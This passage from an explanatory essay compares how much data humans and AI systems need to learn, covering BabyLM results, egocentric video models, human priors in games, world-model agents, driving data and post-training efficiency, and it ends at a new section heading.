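Progress has not been steady. In 2025, the best version of GPT-BERT, which served as a baseline, averaged 63.0 on the language tasks in the larger track, higher than the winning entry's 58.4. In the smaller track, the winner beat the best baseline by one point, 58.3 to 57.3.

GPT-BERT's training text was also not much like what a child hears. Bazin and colleagues estimate that only about 10% of it was speech addressed to children. A third came from Cosmopedia, a collection of text written by a much larger language model. The training text contained no more than 100 million words, but through Cosmopedia, GPT-BERT may have learned some of what the larger model had learned from trillions.

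### What the small models fail to learn

Small models do much worse outside basic grammar. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) describes models built under the rules of the 2026 round, which learn for themselves how to split words into tokens. The best of them on average, trained in the 100-million-word track, had these scores:

| What the test requires | Score from guessing | Model's score |
|---|---|---|
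| Recognising correct grammar (BLiMP) | 50.0% | 78.2% |
| Applying facts about a category to a new member of it | 50.0% | 57.8% |
| Basic knowledge of the world | 50.0% | 55.4% |
| Everyday physical reasoning | 37.5% | 40.0% |
| Keeping track of what is in each of several boxes | 20.0% | 22.3% |

Language models trained on small amounts of text also fail to learn some parts of grammar. To turn "the dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is" to the front. A learner who moved the first "is" would produce "is the dog that barking is hungry?" Bazin and colleagues report that models trained on about 10 million words of transcribed conversations with children failed to follow the correct rule. On another test of forming questions, small models did little better than guessing, and raising the amount of text from 10 million to 50 million words didn't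 help. Several studies have found that by the age of five, children process grammar much as adults do.

Models trained on 4.3 million words of conversations with children got the same BLiMP score as models trained on the same amount of Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues suggest that children and models learn in different ways, or that children use something missing from the transcripts, such as who is speaking to them. They don't conclude that children must be born with special knowledge of grammar, since the failure of current models doesn't settle that question.

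Small models are also poor at using language in conversation. Charpentier and colleagues describe a study that tested whether models recognise when a speaker gives too little information, strays from the subject or breaks other unspoken rules. Models trained on 100 million words did better than those trained on 10 million but much worse than children. The models had the most trouble judging how much information a listener needs.

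In-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from the prompt, doesn't appear reliably at this scale either. Charpentier and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Olsson and others, which found that models need 2.5 to 5 billion tokens to develop the internal mechanism for it. This mechanism finds an earlier example of a pattern in the prompt and continues the pattern in the same way. By Patel's count, 2.5 billion tokens is over 12 times as much language as a person meets by adulthood. A model can therefore learn quickly from its prompt only after training on far more text than any person reads. Better training methods might lower that requirement, and the BabyLM organisers encourage entrants to look for them.

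Poor knowledge of the world is harder to interpret. A child who has heard 50 million words has also spent five years watching cups fall and dogs run, while the model has had only the words. If the missing experience is to blame, adding pictures should help, but so far it hasn't. In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) explain that they closed the track for models trained on pictures because it attracted few entries and none beat the organizers' baseline. Those models learned from captioned photographs, which capture little of what a child experiences. The 2026 round keeps the limits of 10 million and 100 million words and adds a track in which entrants divide 100 million words among English, Dutch and Chinese.

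### Video from a child's point of view

A few projects train models on what a child saw. The SAYCam recordings come from three children who wore head-mounted cameras for about two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months. According to *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025), the recordings total 472 hours, of which 194 come from one child, S. If S was awake for 12 hours a day during the two years of filming, the camera recorded about 2% of S's waking hours in that time.

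In 2024, Vong and colleagues trained a model called CVCL on 61 hours of one child's recordings. The model receives video frames together with the words spoken at the time. Training adjusts it to give similar internal representations to frames and words that occurred together, and different ones to mismatched pairs. If the child often hears "ball" while looking at balls, the model gradually links the word to how balls look. *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) credits CVCL with showing that a model can begin to connect words with what they refer to in this way. *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025) extends this work to all three children, using automatic transcription to obtain seven times as much training data.

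This is evidence that a general learning method can find the meanings of some words from less than 1% of a child's experience, without any inborn knowledge of language. But matching words to objects is only a small part of what a two-year-old can do. CVCL doesn't hold conversations, and most of the words it can learn this way refer to something visible.

Physical understanding seems harder to learn from such video. Psychologists test infants by showing them possible and impossible events and checking which surprises them more. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* uses a version of this test on models trained to predict what comes next in a video. A model passes if it makes larger prediction errors on the impossible event. The paper argues that training on video closer to what children see may not be enough, and that learners may need something besides visual data.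 Models trained on recordings can't experiment as children do, for example by pushing a cup off a table to see what happens.

BabyView, the largest collection of such recordings, had over 800 hours of video in 2025, but these came from 31 children, an average of about 26 hours each. *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience* (2025) reports a word error rate of 35% for the automatic transcripts of these videos. A model that learns poorly from the recordings may do so partly because its data are worse than the child's.

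Some projects also use help that a child wouldn't have. *BabyVLM-V2* (2025) built its training set from SAYCam by having another model score how well each clip matched the words spoken over it, then discarding the poor matches. A child also hears speech that doesn't match what they see, such as "we'll see Grandma tomorrow" while they look at a spoon, and has to work out alone that the words don't describe it.

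### How the ratio depends on the count

The table shows how many units of data the model receives for each unit the person receives. The grammar row uses the BabyLM limit of 100 million words, while the other rows use the size of a full training set.

| Model : person | Amounts compared | Assumption that produces the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 : 1 | 200 trillion tokens; 200 million words | The training set is at the top of Patel's range, and only words count |
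| 300,000–800,000 : 1 | 15–40 trillion tokens; 50 million words | The child's count stops at age five, but the model's includes everything it learns |
| 75,000–200,000 : 1 | 15–40 trillion tokens; 200 million words | Only words count, up to adulthood, at one token per word |
| 150–400 : 1 | 15–40 trillion tokens; 100 billion tokens | All the senses count, compressed as an image-reading model might compress them |
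| 2–20 : 1 | 100 million words; 50 million words | Only basic grammar matters, and the model may fall slightly short of people; the higher ratio counts ten passes |
| 7 : 1 | 40 trillion tokens; a blind child's senses to age twelve | Vision would have supplied 99% of the data |
| 1 : 4 | 40 trillion tokens; a sighted child's vision to age twelve | Each token counts as 16 bits of storage |
| 1 : 15 | 40 trillion tokens; a sighted child's vision to age twelve | Each token counts as 4 bits of information, with little compression of the vision |
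| 1 : 57 | 10 trillion tokens; a sighted child's vision to age four | Each optic nerve fibre carries 10 bytes a second, as LeCun assumed |

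## Games, driving and what a learner already knows

A person who picks up an unfamiliar game already knows a great deal about objects, whereas a network with random parameters starts with no knowledge. Researchers can test how much prior knowledge matters by preventing people from using it or by building it into programs.

### What a good guess is worth

Suppose a game has a door and 1,000 objects, which the player can carry one at a time. One object always opens the door, and it is the only one that looks like a key. Each of the others opens the door at random half the time.

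An experienced player puts the odds on the key at 9 to 1. A newcomer who has never seen a key gives every object the same chance, so the odds on the key are 1 to 999. Each time the door opens for someone carrying the key, Bayes's rule doubles the odds, because that result is twice as likely if the key is the right object. After $n$ openings in a row,

$$\text{odds now}=\text{odds at the start}\times 2^{n}$$

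To be 99% sure, a player needs odds of 99 to 1. The experienced player reaches those odds after 4 openings and the newcomer after 17, a modest difference given that the newcomer's starting odds were about 9,000 times worse.

The newcomer loses far more time deciding what to test. If he tries objects in random order and discards each one after a single failure, he will spend about 1,000 tries on wrong objects before he reaches the key, while the experienced player starts with the key. In this example, prior knowledge helps the learner mainly in choosing what to test.

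### Hiding what people know

For *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) built a game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a pink monster, fetches a key and reaches a door. They then redrew it so that its appearance helped players less, but kept the shortest route the same. They recruited 120 people online for each version and told them nothing about the goal.

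| Version of the game | Average time | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
| Objects drawn misleadingly, such as spikes as ice creams | 6.1 minutes | 13.7 |
| Background drawn to resemble platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes | 10.7 |
| The same background, with no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 minutes | 14.8 |
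| Plain blocks, hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
| All of these visual cues hidden at once | 20 minutes | 40 |

Nearly everyone who played the original version fetched the key before going to the door. When the key and door were plain blocks, only 42 of 120 people did. In the hardest version, people moved almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the game. So many gave up that Dubey and colleagues raised the payment from $1 to $2.25. The average of 20 minutes may therefore understate the difficulty.

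For comparison, Dubey and colleagues trained a reinforcement-learning agent on smaller versions of the game, using a curiosity reward (a bonus for exploring). Hiding what the objects were, where they were or what the player could stand on made no significant difference to the agent. But it needed nearly twice as many interactions when similar things no longer looked alike. They attribute this to the agent's convolutional network, which applies the same pattern detectors across the whole image and so has a built-in assumption about similarity.

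The experiment supports the complaint that the usual comparison is unfair, but it doesn't remove the gap. In a simpler game, people needed about 3,000 key inputs with normal graphics and 6,500 with unfamiliar ones, while the agent needed about 4 million for either. The unfamiliar graphics cut the ratio of agent inputs to human inputs only from about 1,300 to about 600. Even the hardest version of the larger game took people 20 minutes, or roughly 60,000 inputs at the same rate. The players still knew that things fall and that the left arrow key usually moves a character left, so the experiment doesn't show how fast a person with no relevant knowledge would learn.

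Prior knowledge can also mislead. Dubey and colleagues gave 30 people a game with a robot, a princess and rewards hidden in empty space. The players assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### Building knowledge into a program

*Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) describes EMPA, a program that starts with some of the assumptions people make. EMPA assumes that objects of the same kind behave alike, that they affect one another only by contact, and that the same contact always has the same result. It also allows for objects that chase or avoid others.

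EMPA considers many possible descriptions of a game's rules and favours those that best explain what has happened so far. It plans routes to kinds of object it hasn't touched yet, because touching them reveals the most about the rules. It then uses the most probable description to simulate the game and plan how to win.

Tsividis and colleagues tested EMPA and 300 people on 90 small games, with 20 people playing each one. The objects appeared as plain coloured blocks. They measured efficiency by how many levels a player completed and in how few steps. EMPA was within a factor of ten of human efficiency on 79 games, and did better than people on about two-thirds of the 90. DDQN, a standard deep-learning program, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In one game about pushing boxes into holes, EMPA completed all five levels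 in under 1,000 steps. DDQN took 250,000 steps to complete two and never completed the rest.

Even with only ten kinds of object, there are more than $3.6\times10^{37}$ possible descriptions of a game. But if each observation ruled out half of them, about 125 observations would be enough to find the right one. Exploring well therefore matters a great deal. EMPA failed at many of the games when Tsividis and colleagues replaced its planned exploration with mostly random moves.

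EMPA's designers gave it a great deal of help. It described possible rules in the same programming language as the games themselves, so its descriptions were well suited to the rules it had to find. It also received a list of objects and their positions, whereas people and DDQN had to pick these out from an image or learn what the input meant. Tsividis and colleagues leave open whether the approach would work as well in worlds that fit its assumptions less closely. Their result shows that suitable knowledge can close the gap in learning efficiency in simple games, but EMPA's designers supplied that knowledge, and a neural network would have to learn it.

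### Raising chicks and networks on the same images

Newborn chicks allow a more controlled comparison, because experimenters can decide everything a chick sees from the moment it hatches. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* describes an experiment in which 35 chicks hatched in darkness and lived in separate white chambers with screens on two walls. For the first week, each chick saw only one object, a virtual shape turning through 60 degrees. In the second week, one screen showed that object from a new angle and the other showed an unfamiliar object. A trial counted as correct if the chick spent more time with the familiar object. The chicks recognised their object from all 11 new viewpoint ranges.

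Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, trained vision transformers on 80,000 images from a camera moving around inside a virtual copy of the chamber. These networks have no built-in assumption about the spatial structure of images. Training adjusted them to represent images similarly if the images occurred within 300 milliseconds of each other. All but the smallest networks did about as well as the chicks or better. Lee, Gujarathi and Wood (2021), in *Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, had already found that convolutional networks could do the same task.

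80,000 images cover a little over two hours at ten images a second. Pandey and colleagues estimate that a chick receives about 430,000 images in its first day, so the networks had fewer distinct images. But training repeated each image 100 times, for a total of 8 million viewings, while a chick receives about 3 million images in its first week.

The networks also had an easier test than the chicks, which were given no labels. To get an answer from the networks, Pandey and colleagues added a final layer and trained it on labelled images of both objects. In the main test, these images covered 11 of the 12 ranges of view. The networks still matched the chicks when the labelled images came from only one range, but Pandey and colleagues claim only that the networks did better than chance when there were no labels.

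Another difference is that the chicks chose where to look. In *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023), artificial agents had to collect their own images by moving around the virtual chambers. They developed a preference for the object, as chicks do, but tended to recognise it only from familiar angles, while almost all the chicks recognised it from new ones. A network that starts without knowledge of objects can therefore learn to recognise one from what a chick sees, but learning was harder when the network had to explore.

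### Practising inside a learned model

For a long time, the best game-playing programs made up for their lack of prior knowledge with practice. AlphaStar, which played the strategy game StarCraft II, first learned from 971,000 human games, or about 18 years of play. It then played against itself for the equivalent of 13,300 years, according to an estimate in *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* based on the speed of its training. AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the game's top rank. A person can become competitive in well under a year.

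A program needs much less real practice if it learns a world model. *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) explains that once the model predicts the game closely enough, the program can improve by playing inside the model, and needs the real game only to make the model more accurate. EfficientZero V2, by Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *EfficientZero V2*, works as follows:

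1. It plays the real game for a while and stores what happened.
2. It compresses each image into a short internal description, and learns to predict the next description and reward from the current description and a possible move.
3. Before each real move, it tries out several sequences of moves in the model and chooses the most promising.
4. It learns to prefer the moves this search recommends, so its next search starts from better guesses.
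5. It goes back over old experience with its improved model, and so learns more from the same play.

Wang and colleagues tested the program on 26 Atari games, with about two hours of play on each. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the human score is 1, its median was 1.29 and its mean was 2.43, raised by a few very high scores. It beat the human score on only 15 of the 26 games. It scored 61,810 on Asterix, against 8,503 for people, but only 100 on Private Eye, where people scored 69,571. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* notes that programs do best at games that reward quick reactions and give points often. They struggle in games where a player has to explore a large area or wait a long time for a reward, which is where people's knowledge of doors, keys and mazes should help most.

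Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objects that imagined practice is still practice. AlphaZero, a program for board games such as chess, trained on 40 million games against itself. Byrnes would find it interesting if AlphaZero could have learned the rules from 100 real games and played the rest inside its own model, but he would still consider the 40 million games an important fact about how it learned. A person who replays a chess game in her head could also have spent that time watching or playing a real one.

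Another commenter asked whether people might run such simulations unconsciously and much faster than real time. Byrnes didn't find this plausible. If he is right, EfficientZero V2 learns from as little real play as people do, but only with far more simulated play. An engineer whose robot breaks after 100 falls cares mainly about the amount of real practice, but the simulated play also matters to someone asking whether the program learns as people do.

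### From Dreamer to programs that read the rules

Minecraft is a harder test than Atari because the player has to gather materials and make tools in a different world each time. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), a program called Dreamer learned to find diamonds from scratch, without human examples, within 100 million steps. At Minecraft's 20 steps a second, that is about 58 days of play. Experienced players take about 20 minutes to find a diamond, not counting the time they spent learning the game.

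*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, a program that learned to play Minecraft without live practice. It learned a world model from 2,541 hours of recorded human play and practised only inside that model. In 1,000 one-hour attempts at the real game, it made an iron pickaxe in 29% and found diamonds in 0.7%. It did much better than an earlier program that used 100 times as much data, but was still far less reliable than an experienced person.

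For comparison, Hafner and colleagues also trained Gemma 3, which already had general knowledge from text and images, to imitate the players. It made the iron pickaxe 11% of the time. This was better than a program that learned to imitate the players from scratch, so general knowledge evidently helped, but a model of the game itself helped more.

Dreamer 4 also learned a lot from watching. When Hafner and colleagues supplied the players' key presses and mouse movements for only 100 of the 2,541 hours of video, its world model kept 85% of the benefit of having them all by one measure of image quality and 100% by another. In another test, they supplied these inputs only for Minecraft's ordinary world. The model kept 76% to 80% of the benefit in two other regions that it had only watched, where the landscapes and objects are different. This is a small-scale version of how a teenager might learn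 about traffic from the passenger seat and then need only a little practice with the pedals.

Most programs of this kind learn each game separately. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) reports a single model for all 26 Atari games that scored 110.4% of the human level with the same limit on play. That is well below EfficientZero V2's mean of 243%, but a single model that learns many games is closer to what the definitions of AGI require.

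In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World* (November 2026), Zhang, Cui and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the rules of various games and control problems, including StarCraft battles, by having it read their source code. It then wrote a program for each one. The researchers report that these programs matched or beat conventional reinforcement learning with substantially less experience, and that some tasks needed no trial and error.

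Zhang and colleagues also found that access to the source code helped, which a new player doesn't get, so the result doesn't show that Astra could have discovered all the rules with so little practice. But it does suggest that much of the practice in ordinary reinforcement learning goes into finding out how the game works. On ARC-AGI-3, where Astra had to find that out by playing, it still used fewer moves than most people who succeeded. Astra had also had an enormous amount of pretraining, whereas AlphaStar was trained only on StarCraft.

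### What genes can supply

People may also owe some of their head start to evolution, which would be unfair to leave out if it worked like pretraining. Patel replies in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that the genome is far too small to contain a trained model. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, which assumes a whole byte for each of its 3 billion base pairs. There are only four possible bases, so two bits are enough:

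$$3\times10^{9}\times2\text{ bits}=6\times10^{9}\text{ bits}=750\text{ megabytes}$$

The correction strengthens his argument. If a leading model has five trillion parameters and each takes one byte, the model is over 6,000 times as large as the genome. The human brain has about 150 trillion connections between nerve cells, so even if the whole genome described the brain, it would have only one bit for every 25,000 connections.

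This rules out inheriting a separate value for each connection, but a short rule can still produce a large, regular structure. For example, a gene that makes neighbouring cells in the eye connect to neighbouring cells in the brain could arrange millions of connections. Genes could therefore supply a general tendency to notice objects, but the genome is too small to store anything like a language model's knowledge of chemistry.

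They could also supply the brain's architecture. Even a simple design feature like convolution may explain why convolutional networks scored 7.3% higher than the main type of transformer on the chick task. The brain might also have a better learning rule. Nobody knows exactly how it adjusts its connections, but *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that its method is unlikely to be much better than the one developers use, since the known methods modelled on biology don't perform as well on today's computers.

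Adam Marblestone suggested on Patel's podcast that evolution's most important contribution was a set of drives, such as hunger, curiosity and interest in other people. Drives could make a child seek out useful experience, much as the experienced player in the door example goes straight to the key. The best evidence comes from games with rare rewards. Agent57, a program with built-in rewards for novelty, beat the standard human score on all 57 games in an Atari collection, including several on which earlier programs had failed. But this result shows how well Agent57 eventually played, not how quickly it learned. Byrnes doesn't think drives explain most of the gap. He expects the main cause to be a way of learning with world models that nobody has discovered yet.

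If genes mainly supply architecture, learning rules and drives, they are more like a network's design than its pretraining. Developers also spent decades finding good designs, and nobody counts that work as part of a model's training data. Evolution may explain why people learn efficiently, but that doesn't mean they learn less efficiently than they seem to.

### Driving, counted more fairly

The driving comparison changes when it includes the teenager's earlier life. The table converts miles to hours, assuming an average speed of 30 miles an hour.

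| Experience | Approximate hours |
|---|---|
| A teenager's driving practice | 20 |
| A teenager's waking life up to age 16 | 93,000 |
| Waymo's 200 million driverless miles | 6.7 million |
| Tesla's 10 billion miles with supervised self-driving software | 330 million |

Waymo's total is over 300,000 times the teenager's practice but only about 70 times the teenager's waking life. Patel says self-driving systems needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as a person, even counting those 16 years. Tesla's mileage, at about 3,600 times the teenager's waking life, supports this, but Waymo's doesn't.

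Both mileages measure distance driven, not training data. Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles, which would raise its total if those miles count as practice. The learners also don't reach the same standard, since few people would get into a taxi whose driver had practised for only 20 hours.

The cars may also need more data because their computers only have room for small networks, which generally need more examples than larger ones to reach the same performance. According to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, Tesla's Hardware 4 has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion parameters at four bits each. The brain has over 4,000 times that many connections, though nobody knows how many parameters one connection is equivalent to.

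Byrnes accepts that 30 hours of lessons and a company's total mileage are not comparable. He instead imagines a developer letting a learning program spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, then giving it 30 hours of driving practice. He says no known algorithm would then drive as well as a human. If one existed, he reasons, somebody would have used it, because this would be much easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done.

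The essay's author replies that such a program might be too big for a car. That could explain why no company sells one, but a researcher could still test it in a data centre with a simulated car. Patel's example of robots also supports Byrnes. A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, whereas millions of hours of demonstrations haven't been enough to teach robots complex, open-ended tasks.

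The author concedes that some algorithmic ideas are still missing, but gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied real driving. At eight hours a day, that is nearly 200 times the 30 hours in Byrnes's challenge, but only about a sixteenth of a teenager's waking life. If the guess is right, the program would need far more driving than a person but much less total experience.

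## Learning a new skill after training

Counting a teenager's whole life makes the driving comparison fairer, but a teenager's life and a model's training are still very different. Another approach is to treat pretraining as the model's childhood and ask how much each learner then needs to pick up one more skill. A trained model can learn a new skill in three ways.

| Route | What goes in | What changes | How long it lasts |
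|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | A manual, examples or corrections, placed in the prompt | The intermediate numbers the model computes for that prompt | Until the session ends |
| Post-training | Experts' worked examples, or practice problems with a way to check the answers | The parameters, for every user | Until later training overwrites it |
| Continual learning | Whatever the model meets while people use it | Saved notes, or some of the parameters | Until someone deletes the notes or later training overwrites the change |

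### Learning from the prompt

In-context learning needs the least material. In the February 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Anthropic's chief executive recalls giving an early model a list of house sizes and prices. The model continued the pattern, in effect fitting a line to numbers it had never seen, though not very well.

Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues set a much harder test in *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (2023). Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea, has fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence online, so models could hardly have learned it in pretraining. The researchers gave models a grammar book, a word list and some translated sentences, and one person learned Kalamang from the same materials. Each translation was scored from 0 to 100 by how closely its letter sequences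 matched a reference translation. The best model score was 44.7 for translating into English, compared with 51.6 for the person, and 45.8 for translating into Kalamang, compared with 57.0. Aycock and colleagues later found that almost all of the models' benefit from the book came from its example sentences rather than its explanations of grammar.

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of material. Experts wrote or assembled 500 sets of documents that models were unlikely to have seen, such as the laws of an invented country or the manual for a fictional drone delivery service, and wrote 1,899 tasks based on them. Without the documents, a model solved less than 1% of the tasks. With them, ten leading models of late 2025 solved 17.2% on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%.

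The marking was strict. Each task had an average of 16.6 yes-or-no criteria, and an answer had to meet all of them. If a model met each criterion 91.7% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would pass

$$0.917^{16.6}\approx 0.24$$

or 24% of tasks. Real mistakes tend to come together, so this isn't an estimate of how much GPT-5.1 learned, but a low score is compatible with learning most of the material. In one task, a user asked for an urgent drone delivery and demanded a command that bypassed the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused because the manual contained no such command. But its safe alternative left out the compulsory request for airspace, the drone's number and the destination, so it met only two of the four criteria.

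About 35% of GPT-5.1's failures involved the wrong format, which has little to do with learning. However, 55% involved ignoring something in the documents and 62% involved misapplying something in them. A single answer could fail in all three ways. Models did worst on tasks that required them to work out a law from experimental data or explore a simulated environment, and solved about 11% of these.

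The documents don't seem to be the problem. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced about 17,500 requirements from the benchmark back to the tasks and documents, and found that only 0.4% could not be derived from them. It also tried twelve methods for helping models use the documents, but these gave limited gains over putting everything in the prompt.

CL-bench shows that these models learned unreliably from what they read, but we can't infer from a score of 23.7% how a person would have done. The experts spent about 20 hours on each set of documents and its tasks, so someone who read a set for an hour would probably miss some of the criteria too.

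*HERO'S JOURNEY* (Zheng, Misra and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people directly, using a text game in which the player has to defeat a guardian with the right weapon. The player has to work out the rule for choosing weapons from accounts of earlier fights. In one version, the guardian's class determines the weapon's size and the guardian's role determines its colour, so a player who has read about enough fights can choose the right weapon for a new combination of class and role. On average, people beat the strongest model by 13% on a score that rewards winning in few attempts, and by 30% on stating the rule. Replacing familiar fantasy words with invented ones made little difference to the models' performance.

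These results are limited because Zheng and colleagues recruited only seven people and didn't test the companies' most capable models. The models they tested included GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash.

*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) compared models with 50 people who played a game in a live competition. Models that reasoned at length matched or beat people at drawing conclusions from evidence, but did worse at sampling, the part of the game where players gather evidence. The best models may have improved at sampling since then, given that GPT-6 Astra explored unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most of the successful players.

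### What a prompt can hold

Amodei says a million tokens is a lot, equal to days or weeks of reading for a person, but someone in a new job learns from more than that. At Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour, a person who works 40 hours a week for six months takes in about 2.1 million words at work, or about 2.8 million tokens. A million-token prompt would hold a little over two months of those words, not counting anything the person saw or did.

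Models also use long prompts less well than short ones. Dou and colleagues found that success rates fell as the input grew. Claude Opus 4.5's rate fell most steeply, by over 20% between the shortest and longest inputs. Tasks with longer documents may also be harder in other ways, so length may not be the only cause.

Amodei considers this an engineering problem. A model may do badly on long prompts if its developer trained it on shorter ones, and serving long prompts is expensive because the computer has to keep the intermediate numbers for every token in memory. Patel pointed out to him that prompts grew from about 2,000 tokens to 128,000 between 2020 and 2023, but had grown much less since. Customers would pay a lot for a model that could remember a year's work, so if the problem were only engineering, we might expect companies to have made more progress.

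Even a prompt of unlimited length would not change the model's parameters, so the model would never get better at learning from records, no matter how many it read.

### Hundreds of experts and thousands of attempts

Post-training changes the parameters, but it takes far more material. Patel claims in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that each skill requires at least hundreds of experts, who write example answers and marking criteria and explain their reasoning. He compares this to a person needing a couple of decades of courses, with hundreds of professors and millions of exercises, to learn how to tidy up a Word file.

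His evidence for these numbers is indirect, mainly job advertisements and the billions of dollars a year that companies earn by supplying such data. He also cites an estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by only four months. He thinks they catch up so quickly because data drives progress, and a rival can collect data by querying a company's public model but can't copy its training methods that way.

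This is good evidence that developers use a lot of expert data, but weaker evidence that models need that much. A developer that pays 300 lawyers may have found that 30 weren't enough, or may never have tried using only 30.

Amodei disagrees about the purpose of the data, saying that Anthropic doesn't aim to teach a model every skill separately. He compares today's post-training to the early days of pretraining. GPT-1, trained mostly on fiction, didn't generalise well to other kinds of text, but GPT-2 did after training on a wide range of web pages. He expects models to generalise better in the same way as developers train them on a wider range of tasks. If he is right, the hundredth skill should take much less training than the first. Patel asked why companies would then build practice environments for particular programs such as Slack, and Amodei replied that he could speak only for Anthropic.

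### How little a pass or fail teaches

Reinforcement learning often gives the model only one piece of feedback per attempt, which is whether the final answer was right. If the chance of success is $p$, the average information in that result, in bits, is

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A more surprising result carries more information. When a model succeeds 1% of the time, a success carries 6.6 bits, but a failure carries only about 0.014 bits because the model was almost certain to fail. The average is about 0.08 bits per attempt. Showing the model the correct answer would supply 6.6 bits every time, about 82 times as much.

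The average information per attempt reaches its maximum, one bit, when the model succeeds half the time. An expert's worked examples can therefore make later practice more productive. If they raise the success rate from 1% to 50%, each attempt provides 12 times as much information. At 99%, the average falls back to 0.08 bits, the same as at 1%, so practising what the model can already do also provides little information.

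In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord extends this calculation to account for the length of each attempt. He estimates that for most of pretraining, each token gives the model about 3 bits of information. In reinforcement learning, a model may write 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it gets one bit or less, which is at least 30,000 times less information per token. On a long task that takes a million tokens, it is at least three million times less.

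Ord points out several weaknesses in his own argument. The figures are upper limits, and a model may learn much less in either kind of training. A developer can award partial marks, which carry more information than a pass or fail. Some bits are also more useful than others, since finding out whether a plan worked helps more than learning the exact wording of a hasty comment on a website.

He suggests that reinforcement learning succeeds despite the small amount of information because it teaches narrow skills in depth. Those skills still take a lot of computation to improve this way. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses OpenAI's published results to compare this training with letting a model reason for longer when it answers. Reinforcement learning typically needed a 10,000-fold increase in computation to match the gain from a 100-fold increase in reasoning.

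People learning a skill usually don't have to wait for the final result to know how well they are doing. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that a teenager learning to drive has a sense from the start of how well it is going. A driver who takes a bend too wide can correct the mistake without crashing first. Researchers use the term "value function" for an estimate of how well a task is going. Sutskever expects better value functions to make reinforcement learning more efficient, but he doesn't think they are the main thing missing, because a program could learn the same things without them, only more slowly.

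### Training on a single problem

There is evidence that post-training can work with very little data. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on a single maths problem. Its score on a test of 500 other problems rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score it reached when they trained it on 1,209 problems that included that one.

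The researchers ranked the problems by how much the model's results on each one varied while it trained on the full set, and chose this one from near the top. The choice mattered less than it might seem, because almost every problem they tried raised the score by about 30 points or more, except some that were too hard for the model to get right.

Another problem that worked well as the only training example asks for the wind speed that would put a certain pressure on a sail. Before any training on it, the model gave the correct answer to one decimal place, 12.7, in 58% of attempts. It gave 12.8, the answer listed in the key, in 6%. The model could therefore already do almost everything the problem required, and training on the slightly wrong answer still helped.

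Much of the improvement must have come from getting the model to use abilities it already had. Wang and colleagues found that for some problems, the gain may have come mainly from teaching the model to format its answers correctly. In another experiment, they rewarded the model only for varying its output, whether or not the answers were right, and its score rose by 27.4 points, nearly three-quarters of the rise from 36.0% to 73.6%.

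The model made 1,024 attempts at the sail problem in each training step and trained for about 1,400 steps before it began to overfit, a total of about 1.4 million attempts. After that, its reasoning on that problem became a mixture of correct calculations and gibberish in several languages, though it still reasoned normally on the other problems. The training used far fewer problems than a student's revision but far more attempts, so whether it was more efficient depends on which of the two is counted.

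*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) extended the method to other subjects. Training on one carefully chosen maths problem improved models' results in physics, chemistry and biology, and a problem written to combine several subjects worked better. Both single-problem studies suggest that post-training doesn't always need large amounts of data. But they don't show that a model can learn something entirely new from one problem, because the model must already solve the problem occasionally for the training to work.

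Learning a new rule by changing a model's parameters can take far more examples than infants need. *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning* (2026) trained BabyBERTa, a small model designed for child-sized amounts of text, on a rule for moving words within a sentence. The model needed thousands of example sentences, whereas infants in earlier experiments learned such a rule from fewer than ten. It needed a few hundred for a simpler rule. BabyBERTa is tiny by current standards, and a model with far more pretraining might need many fewer examples, so this comparison is better evidence about the training method than about the best systems.

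### Why new learning can erase old skills

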